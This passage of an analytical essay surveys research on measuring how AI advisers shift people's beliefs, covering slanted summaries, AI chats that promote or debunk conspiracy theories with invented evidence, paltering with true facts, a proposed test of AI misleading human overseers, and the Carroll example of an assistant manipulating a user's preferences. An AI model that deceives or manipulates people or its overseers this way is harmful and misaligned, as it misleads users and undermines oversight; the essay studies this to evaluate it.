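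long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, so a one-off bias of 0.05 becomes a shift of 0.08. In simulations on real network data, the shift reached 8.9 times the one-off bias in the most extreme case. Both results follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed such amplification on an actual platform.

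*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used human readers instead of software. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals, then received an AI version that they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. They judged writers to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, when the writers had used AI.

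Most writers said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. But warning them about this did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI's text, and telling the models to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the distortion. Using a specially trained scoring model to choose among several drafts did reduce it, but writers liked the resulting text less.

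This distortion makes both sides more extreme, so it would largely cancel out in an average like the one Tsirtsis and colleagues used. An audit of rewriting should report changes in direction and extremity separately.

### Linking the text to its influence

Researchers have to assign a slant at random to learn whether it changes minds. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) did this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, the study behind the Yale press release mentioned at the start. They gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Each person read either Wikipedia's text or one of three factually accurate versions by GPT-4o: its default, one with a liberal framing or one with a conservative framing. Participants then answered questions on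 related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the influence of the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked for a slant. Their effect is small, at 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and uncertain. If the four groups were equally large, the 95% interval for the 0.14 estimate runs from about 0.01 to 0.27. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the default summaries in any group. The liberal framing shifted views in all three groups, while the conservative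 framing had a significant effect only on conservatives.

The GPT-4o and Wikipedia texts may differ in length, style and choice of facts as well as framing, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of framing or show that GPT-4o is further from neutral than Wikipedia. Comparing the liberal and conservative versions isolates framing better, because the same model wrote both. Readers of the two versions ended up 0.31 scale points apart, or nearly 8 points out of 100.

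A more detailed experiment could randomize the individual points, including each of the 20 considerations about nuclear power in a reader's text with a probability of one half. Comparing readers who saw a point with those who did not would show how much that point shifts views. With 2,000 readers, a standard deviation of 25 and a retest correlation of 0.8, the standard error for each point would be about 0.7 on a 0 to 100 scale. Researchers could then calculate the coverage gap with more weight on the omissions that shift views most. The analysis should account for the number of points in each text, which would vary, because texts with more factual claims tend to persuade more.

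### Why slant and influence can come apart

A slanted text may not change anyone's views, because readers may already know everything in it, distrust it, or find its arguments weak. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues found that one version of Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as another but did not change more people's minds on policy.

A balanced text can also move people a long way, because what they learn from it depends on what they already knew. Suppose a woman's support for nuclear power follows a simple rule:

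support = 50 + 3 × (points for that she knows − points against that she knows)

Suppose a woman knows eight points in favour and one against, so her support is 71. An adviser gives her five points on each side, a coverage gap of zero. She already knew all five in favour, but four of the five against are new to her. She now knows eight points in favour and five against, and her support falls to 59. Her neighbour reads the slanted answer, which has seven points in favour and four against. He had already heard all eleven, so his rating doesn't change.

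## Judging a shift where the facts can be checked

The woman whose support for nuclear power fell from 71 to 59 had learned four new arguments. If the adviser had made those arguments up, her rating could have fallen just as far. The size of a shift therefore can't show whether an adviser taught people something or misled them. When a question has a known answer, researchers can also check whether people moved towards it.

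### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

Researchers can ask people how likely a claim is to be true, from 0 to 1, before and after the advice. A common way to score each answer is the Brier score, which meteorologists first used for weather forecasts:

error = (belief − truth)²

Here truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the claim is false, and two people who both start at 0.55 each shift by 12 points. One moves down to 0.43, which lowers her squared error from 0.30 to 0.18, and the other moves up to 0.67, which raises his to 0.45.

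Squaring the error also rewards honesty if researchers pay people for accuracy. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely has the lowest expected squared error if she answers 0.7. If the error weren't squared, she would do best by answering 1.

The questions should include both true and false claims. An adviser that made people doubt everything might lower their average belief in false claims from 0.5 to 0.4, and in true ones from 0.7 to 0.6. It would seem to help if only the false claims were tested, but people would be no better at telling true claims from false ones. A better score on the claims discussed also doesn't mean people have learned to judge new ones. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking with an AI lowered belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at judging new claims.

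### One adviser on both sides of the truth

Researchers can also have the same AI argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a quiz that paid people for correct answers. Some participants took it alone, and others chatted with a paid human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

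Participants chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. This looks like a large advantage for the truth, but many of them would have chosen the right answer anyway. If people who take the quiz alone get s% of the answers right, then

influence towards right answers = 88.6 − s

influence towards wrong answers = 45.7 − (100 − s)

If s were 65, Claude's influence would be 23.6 points towards right answers and 10.7 towards wrong ones. If s were 75, the figures would be 13.6 and 20.7, so the influence towards wrong answers would be larger. The group that took the quiz alone is therefore needed to tell which influence is larger. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was higher than in that group when Claude argued for right answers and lower when it argued for wrong ones.

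### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

The largest test of this kind used conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then talked with an AI instructed to argue either for or against the theory. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

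In every experiment but the third, the AI had permission to invent evidence. The average changes in belief were:

| AI | Rise when it promoted the theory | Fall when it debunked the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
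| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the effects in the two directions did not differ significantly. Someone who knew only that a conversation had moved people by about 12 points could not have told whether it had informed or misled them.

None of the experiments included a group that received no persuasion, because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who discussed an unrelated topic. As in the election experiments with two opposing AIs, the measured difference between the groups is reliable, but working out how much each direction of persuasion contributed requires assuming that beliefs would not have changed without the conversations.

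The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people assigned to hear GPT-5.2 argue for the theory. The other three models complied in most conversations, and the fact-checking model rated 41% of Claude's supporting claims false, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Claude raised belief the most of these three even though it had the smallest share of false claims, so that share is a poor guide to how far an AI can mislead people.

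The conversations affected what people were willing to say in public differently from what they believed. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most 9 points, which was not statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

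#### Correcting the false claims

Everyone who had heard an AI argue for a theory then learned that the AI might have lied, and talked with a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the harm. People did end up believing the theory less than they had at the start, but those who had heard only the case against it ended up 12.1 points below their starting point. Being misled and then corrected seems to have left people about 6 points more inclined to believe the theory than being told the truth at once. The correction also came within minutes and included an admission that the first AI had probably used false information. In everyday use, people may never get such a correction.

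#### Requiring accuracy

In the third experiment, standard GPT-4o was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% in the second experiment to 5.9%. Those arguments raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while debunking worked about as well as before.

This is partly because the AI didn't argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85%, the AI raised belief by about 7.6 points, which is 64% of the effect in the second experiment. Refusals therefore account for a little under half of the reduction, and weaker arguments account for the rest.

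The instruction is a promising safeguard, but the evidence for it comes from comparing experiments with separately recruited participants, who were about 11 years younger on average in the third experiment than in the second. Randomly assigning the instruction within one experiment would be a stronger test.

The 7.6 points that remained suggest that checking an adviser's claims one at a time is not enough to judge it. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. An AI can mention a suspicious fact and leave out the ordinary explanation, or put two true facts side by side so that they suggest a false link. Researchers call this paltering. *JANUS* (2026), which tests language models for this kind of distortion, cites earlier research showing that the order of arguments and the precision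 of numbers can also change how people interpret true information.

### Persuasiveness and trust as signs of truth

These experiments show that an AI changing someone's mind is little evidence that its arguments were good. Suppose an AI is equally likely to argue for a false theory or against it, and both kinds of conversation move people by about 12 points on average. Someone whose view moved by that much could infer almost nothing from the shift about which kind of conversation she had.

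A very large shift is better evidence of debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The chance that such a shift came from debunking would then be 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.07), or about 70%, leaving about a 30% chance that the AI misled her. The researchers also chose this comparison after seeing the data.

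Participants' ratings, including trust, were no better as a guide. A company that used them to choose between the AI that promoted theories and the one that debunked them would have picked the first, which misled people. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI promoted a theory and by 0.37 after it debunked one. Participants also rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. They considered the two about equally unbiased.

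The paper contradicts itself on this point, because the debunking AI received higher ratings in an analysis that pools all four experiments. The newer models in the fourth experiment could explain the reversal, or the paper may report the direction of the comparison incorrectly. Either way, people did not reliably trust the misleading AI less.

One reason may be that participants had no way to find out who was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* with questions about science, logic and probability. Each participant discussed five questions with an AI that had answered all, half or none of the earlier questions correctly. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they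 followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time.

Even feedback didn't protect people completely. In the first of the four experiments, 61% of those whose AI had been wrong four times in a row still accepted its answer to the fifth question, which they had been unsure about. About 40% would have switched by chance. Political and moral advice rarely comes with feedback, so people have little opportunity to learn which adviser to trust.

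### Questions too hard to check alone

Trivia and well-known conspiracy theories are fairly easy to look up, but people often rely on an adviser because they can't check the answer themselves. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) proposes an evaluation for such cases. It focuses on people who oversee AI systems, such as an engineer deciding whether to accept AI-written code, but the design would work for any hard question with a known answer.

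Researchers start with a question that participants can't answer unaided. They might supply more documents than anyone could read in the time allowed, or choose a problem from an unfamiliar field. One group gets an AI that argues for the correct answer with good reasoning, and another gets the same model arguing for a wrong answer. The difference in how often the two groups answer correctly measures how far the AI can mislead people. The researchers also ask participants how suspicious they found the AI.

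Another group could get an AI that argues for the correct answer with bad reasons. Manipulative arguments and wrong conclusions usually go together, so this group would help show whether people notice the manipulation or only the wrong conclusion. The evaluation would also measure how often an AI discourages the correct answer without being told to, because a model that can mislead people may rarely do so unprompted.

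The design would benefit from a group of participants who each work alone, like the one in the quiz. Without it, researchers can't separate the harm done by the misleading AI from the help given by the honest one.

Levy and colleagues have not yet tried this with people. In a trial with language models in every role, a model acting as judge could generally spot manipulation on factual questions when it had the source documents, but not without them. Human participants who haven't read the documents would have much the same difficulty.

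### Do beliefs move more than they should?

If researchers don't know the answer to a question, they can still check whether people's beliefs change in a way that fits rational learning. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) develops a test that needs only a series of stated probabilities. The test is based on the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, become more certain.

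The test compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when someone is sure. For a person who updates by the rules of probability,

expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief goes from p to q, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational person can't predict which way new evidence will change her belief, because if she could, she would already have changed it. The average of p − q is therefore zero at every step, and so is the average of the whole expression.

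When someone goes from 0.5 to 0.9, her movement is 0.4² = 0.16. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, also a drop of 0.16. If she then returns to 0.5, her total movement is 0.32, but her uncertainty is back at 0.25, so its net fall is 0.

This return doesn't show that she was irrational, since the equality holds on average and not for each person. Suppose five people reach 0.9 and then receive decisive evidence, except for one who hears a strong objection. If their 0.9 was justified, a fair outcome would be:

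| Path | People | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.9 → 1 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 → 0.9 → 0.5 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 | +0.32 |

The differences add up to 4 × (−0.08) + 0.32 = 0. If half the people in a large group, rather than a fifth, returned to 0.5, the average difference would be 0.12. Movement would then be too large, suggesting that the first conversation had pushed people further than its evidence justified.

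#### What the test misses

The expression (2p − 1)(p − q) is zero whenever p is 0.5, so an adviser could push everyone from 0.5 to 0.9 with no evidence and still pass a single before-and-after comparison. This seriously limits the test in experiments like those on conspiracy theories, where people started at about 55 out of 100. A move from 0.55 to 0.69 gives a difference of only 0.1 × (−0.14) = −0.014. To use the test on an AI adviser, researchers need people who start further from the middle, or several measurements over time.

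If the truth is known, researchers can add it as the last step, where belief moves to 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose an adviser moves people to 0.9 on many claims, but only half are true. The average movement in the last step is then 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41, while uncertainty falls by only 0.09. The two would be equal if 90% of the claims were true, so the gap shows that the adviser left people overconfident.

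People's views can also move too much for reasons other than manipulation. Random error in their answers adds about 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to measured movement per step if the error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. People may also forget sound evidence. In data from more than 3,000 forecasters of world events, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified, and they judged ordinary reporting error too small to explain it. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Because failing the test doesn't by itself show manipulation, researchers need to compare advised people with a control group.

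### Steering decisions without shifting the average

Even a perfectly rational person who hears only true information can end up doing what someone else wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, so without more information she acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He can choose which test to run but must report its result honestly.

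His best choice is a test that always comes back positive for guilty defendants and also does so for 3 in 7 innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

| Test result | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's belief in guilt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | Convict |
| Negative | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. Her average belief in guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the test, so a study that reported only the average shift would find no influence.

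Other measures would also miss the problem. Her beliefs pass the movement test, since both sides equal 0.06, and their average squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.15. But her decisions are no more accurate, because she wrongly acquits 30 guilty people without the test and wrongly convicts 30 innocent people with it. A test that was always right would lead to 30 convictions and no mistakes.

An AI adviser could do something similar by choosing which true findings to describe to people who are close to a decision, such as whether to vote for a new reactor. Its users would usually be in a weaker position than the judge. Unlike the prosecutor, an adviser can leave out a result, which is why audits of omission are needed. Its users also may not know how it chose the findings, whereas the judge knows how the prosecutor chose the test. Suppose the judge wrongly believed that only 1 in 10 innocent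 people test positive. A positive result would then raise her belief in guilt to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.81, instead of 0.5. Her average belief would rise from 0.3 to 0.49, although every result she heard was true.

To detect this kind of steering, researchers must record what people decide as well as what they believe. They can also give a randomly chosen group all the evidence the adviser had. In the courtroom example, that group would convict 30% of defendants, and the prosecutor's choice of test would account for the other 30 percentage points.

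## Judging a shift where no answer is agreed

Moral and political questions often have no agreed answer to score people against. A fact-check can establish how much space a farm pig has, but not how to weigh its suffering against cheap food.

Suppose 500 people have the conversation about a meat tax described earlier. Their average support rises from 30 to 50, while a control group stays at 30. The adviser told them four true facts about how pigs and chickens live on large farms. It also told them that they pay for these conditions whenever they buy bacon, and it left out what the tax would cost farmers and poor families. The influence is 20 points and every factual claim is accurate, but that doesn't settle whether the adviser influenced them well.

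Most proposals for judging a change of moral view rely on how it came about. The criterion may be the means the adviser used, whether a trusted process would have had the same effect, or whether people endorse the change on reflection. Scoring people by whether they reached the right view of the tax would not work, because its supporters and opponents would draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Refusing to call any change an improvement would mean condemning every sermon, novel and campaign against slavery along with the adviser. It would also put people's first answers beyond criticism, even if they came from habit or a headline.

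### The means the adviser used

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI persuades rationally when it offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It manipulates when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves.

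On this account, manipulation wrongs people even if it leads them to a good conclusion, because it fails to respect their capacity to reason. Rational persuasion can still lead to harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child turns out to be allergic to an ingredient.

The main advantage of this standard is that people who disagree about the meat tax can agree that nobody should lie about it. Developers can also apply the standard before release by searching a model's answers for manipulative tactics, as Akbulut and colleagues did with Gemini.

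Judging the means often requires an answer to the disputed moral question. The sentence about bacon is an appeal to guilt, one of the eight tactics in the Gemini study. The philosopher Robert Noggle, on whose work Akbulut and colleagues draw, describes manipulation as inducing a "faulty mental state". But guilt about bacon is faulty only if buying bacon is nothing to feel guilty about. Someone who thinks factory farming is a serious wrong will see the sentence as a relevant reason, while someone who thinks animals matter little will see it as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotions can be part of good reasoning, so the standard can't rule out all emotional appeals. They also concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, because a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client's body in the same session.

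Some philosophers focus on secrecy instead. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. By that definition, the sentence about bacon is less of a problem than the missing costs, since readers can see an appeal to guilt but can't see what the adviser left out. Secrecy is easier to check for than faulty emotion, but checking for it misses open pressure, such as a friend saying "you'd do it if you loved me".

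Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm of manipulation is to people's autonomy, their control over their own decisions. In a reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) object that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They argue that researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

A manipulative sentence and a shift can occur in the same conversation without one causing the other. In the Gemini experiments, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of tests. The model may, for instance, have appealed to guilt mostly with people who were already resisting.

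Researchers could remove the sentence about bacon from a random half of the conversations about the meat tax. If support still rose to 49 without it, the sentence would count against the adviser but explain almost none of the shift.

### What citizens conclude after deliberating

Researchers can also compare an adviser's influence with that of a process people already trust. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues chose deliberative polls, which James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again.

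This standard is appealing because people can accept the procedure without agreeing on what conclusion it should reach. Participants hear from people who disagree with them, so they are likely to encounter considerations they had missed. Hewitt and colleagues argue that participants who change their minds do so mainly because they recognize reasons they endorse.

The benchmark draws on four American polls from 2019 to 2023, each with between 393 and 962 participants. The polls covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and chatbots. More than half of the 65 proposals are about chatbots, such as the proposal that people should be free to have romantic relationships with them.

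In the AI experiment, software randomly assigned each of the 4,088 participants to one of 12 topics (or to the travel chat) and to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. In the policy conversations, the researchers gave the model only one hidden instruction, which was not to reveal its name or company. On average, these conversations lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

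#### How closely the chats matched the polls

Changes in the polls were positively related to changes after the AI conversations, and the relation was significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). After the travel conversations, it was not significant for either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This suggests that discussing the topic was responsible, but the travel group was only about a third as large, so its averages are noisier and a real relation would be harder to detect.

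A relation can be statistically significant without being close. In a simple correlation test, these p-values would correspond to correlations of about 0.43 across the 29 political proposals and 0.42 across the 36 about chatbots. If the changes followed a bell curve centered on zero, a correlation of 0.43 would mean that the chats and the polls moved average opinion in the same direction on about 64% of proposals, compared with 50% by chance. The true correlation may be higher, because random error in both sets of results weakens the measured one.

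Disagreement shrank in the polls but not after the AI chats. The spread of people's views fell by 0.13 in the polls and grew by about 0.1 after the chats, though not significantly more than in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) and barely changed after the chats (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more likely than fellow citizens to tell people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

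An invented proposal with equal numbers of supporters and opponents shows how average opinion can match while disagreement doesn't:

| | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| After deliberation | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 3 |
| After an AI conversation | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7 |

The average rises by half a point in both cases, so the benchmark's main comparison would score them as a perfect match. But deliberation brought the two sides closer together, while the AI only made supporters more enthusiastic.

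#### Whether the same direction means the same process

An adviser could also match the deliberative polls by inventing evidence for their conclusions, so a match doesn't show that people changed their minds for good reasons. Hewitt and colleagues call a match only a first indication that the influence is acceptable, and they advise against training models to achieve one. A model trained that way could learn to lead people to a deliberative poll's conclusions without getting them to deliberate.

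Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that no deliberative process is free of bias, because somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, which is why the benchmark leaves out immigration. A chatbot might also do better than a poll, for instance by giving people information that the poll's participants lacked. The researchers therefore recommend investigating large differences one at a time and being especially suspicious of any that benefit the company behind the model.

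Suppose a deliberative poll on the meat tax raised support among similar people from 30 to 38, while the adviser moved people 20 points in the same direction. The adviser may have produced the extra 12 points by leaving out the costs, which farmers in the poll would have mentioned, or by explaining life on the farms more clearly than the briefing materials did. The difference is a good reason to look at the conversations again, but it isn't enough to judge them.

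### Whether people endorse the change

Asking the people themselves seems more respectful than either approach. If they think about it for a week and say they are glad their view of the tax changed, an outsider needs a strong reason to overrule them.

Asking people whether they approve of a shift in their views is a flawed test, because they already hold the new view when they answer. Someone who has come to give animal suffering more weight will naturally think it is good that they do, so completely successful brainwashing would get the best possible score.

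*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally examines what an AI system should aim for if it can change the preferences of the person it serves. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it finds that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

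#### Judging by earlier or later preferences

Another of their examples puts numbers on the disagreement. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. His original self values each round of this at −100, while the believer values it at +100. If doing nothing is worth zero to his original self, three rounds add up as follows:

| Whose preferences count | Calculation | Total |
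|---|---|---|
| Bob's before the influence | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Bob's at the start of each round | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
| Bob's afterwards | +100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

The same events are terrible or excellent depending on which version of Bob judges them. The middle total also depends on how long the influence lasts. It is −100 after one round, zero after two and positive from the third, so the AI looks better the longer Bob remains a believer.

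Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a change that seems desirable, such as that of someone who hates exercise, starts training at a coach's urging and comes to love it. There, most people would trust the later self. The preferences are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference, and judging a shift by endorsement requires some other standard for deciding which self's endorsement counts.

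Always siding with the earlier self fails too. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, even though by then he would hate the life. Relying on earlier preferences can also lock in a view that someone would later have had good reason to abandon.

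#### Idealized preferences

Some philosophers appeal to what people would want if they were fully informed, calm and impartial. This standard favours neither the earlier nor the later self, but nobody can put a survey participant in that state. The moral dispute also returns when we define "impartial". Requiring a judge of the meat tax to be impartial between humans and pigs almost settles the question in favour of the tax, while requiring impartiality only between humans somewhat favours its opponents.

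A more measurable standard is what people would have come to want without the AI, which a control group roughly shows. But this standard treats how opinions ordinarily develop as the ideal. People in the control group may have stayed at 30 because they never learned how the animals live.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that avoids choosing between selves. Influence is "unambiguously desirable" if, for every set of preferences the person might come to have,

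value of the influence ≥ value of doing nothing

If both the earlier and the later self prefer the influence, it is hard to object to it on the person's behalf. But few important changes would meet this rule, because a real change of values usually involves some disagreement between the two selves. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies the rule. Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria and conclude that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical.

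#### When the earlier self would agree

The rule is more useful when an adviser has changed people's beliefs but not their values. Before the conversation, researchers can use the "suppose" question described earlier to ask a man who rates the meat tax at 30 how he would rate it if it prevented suffering at a level of 80. If he answers 50, and the adviser then convinces him that 80 is correct, a rise in his rating to 50 matches what he said beforehand the facts would justify.

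Using his earlier answer avoids the circularity because the adviser can't have influenced it. The belief still has to be accurate, which researchers can check separately. If the adviser instead doubled the weight he gives to suffering, his earlier self would still rate the tax at 30 on the same facts, so his earlier and current selves would disagree.

### Tests that need no agreed answer

Even when people's values have changed, researchers can assess the shift without deciding whether the meat tax is a good idea. They can measure whether people understand the question, whether they would have accepted the adviser's method, and whether they would revise their new view in response to reasons.

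#### Stating both sides

A week after the conversation, researchers could ask all participants, including the control group, to write the best argument for the tax and the best argument against it. Supporters of the tax would judge whether they would make the argument for it themselves, and opponents would do the same for the argument against it. The judges would not know which participants had talked with the adviser.

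Suppose supporters accept 70% of the advised group's arguments and 50% of the control group's, while opponents accept 40% of the advised group's and 50% of the control group's. The adviser has then taught people one side's arguments and, if anything, left them with a poorer grasp of the other's. Asking only for reasons in favour would not have revealed this.

A good score doesn't prove that the reasons caused the change. In the Swedish experiments on choice blindness, people argued fluently for answers they had never given. The test is better at identifying people who don't understand the case for their new view than at confirming that others do.

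#### Agreeing to the method beforehand

Researchers could describe the adviser's method to people who have not yet talked with it, without revealing the topic or the side it would take, and ask whether they would be willing to form a view this way. These people should not take part in the main experiment, because knowing an adviser's aims can change its influence.

Perhaps 75% of people would accept a conversation that includes true but upsetting facts along with the other side's best reply, but only 30% would accept the same facts without the reply. An adviser that left out the reply would then violate most people's standards, not just the researchers'. Leaving out the topic matters because people are likely to be more tolerant of a method that favours their side.

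This test gives weight to what Carroll and colleagues call meta-preferences, here meaning preferences about how one's own preferences change. Their formal model can't express these directly, which they list as a limitation. But advance agreement isn't decisive either, because some people would refuse to hear upsetting facts they would later be glad to know, and others would happily agree to flattery.

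#### Responding to new reasons

A view that someone holds for a reason should change if that reason turns out to be weaker than they thought. Suppose people in the advised group say they support the tax because it would prevent suffering. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of them about evidence that imports from worse farms would cancel half the benefit. The evidence has to be real, or the researchers would themselves be misleading people.

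In the simple model of support used earlier, 10 of the 50 points are fixed and suffering accounts for the other 40. Halving the benefit should therefore lower support to

10 + 40 / 2 = 30

This is true whether the adviser originally changed people's beliefs or the weight they give to suffering. If support falls only to 47, most of it probably rests on something else, such as guilt, loyalty or a wish to stay consistent. People may also have good reasons they didn't mention, so researchers should ask about them before drawing a conclusion.

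A second group could learn something irrelevant to suffering, such as that a popular actor supports the tax. If the group's support rises by 15 points, its views are easy to move but not responsive to reasons.

The prediction comes from each person's own stated reason, so supporters and opponents of the tax can both accept the result. This also limits the test, because a fanatic with consistent reasons would pass it easily.

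#### Adding what the adviser left out

Researchers can test the effect of the omission in the meat tax conversation by randomly assigning new participants to the original conversation or to one that also covers the costs to farmers and poor families. Suppose average support reaches 50 after the original and 44 after the fuller version. About 6 points of the 20-point shift would then have depended on people not hearing about the costs.

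The other 14 points of the shift remained after people heard the strongest omitted objection, so they are much easier to defend as the result of good arguments. Someone who thinks animal suffering should carry little weight may still regret them, and measuring the 500 people further would not show that he is wrong.
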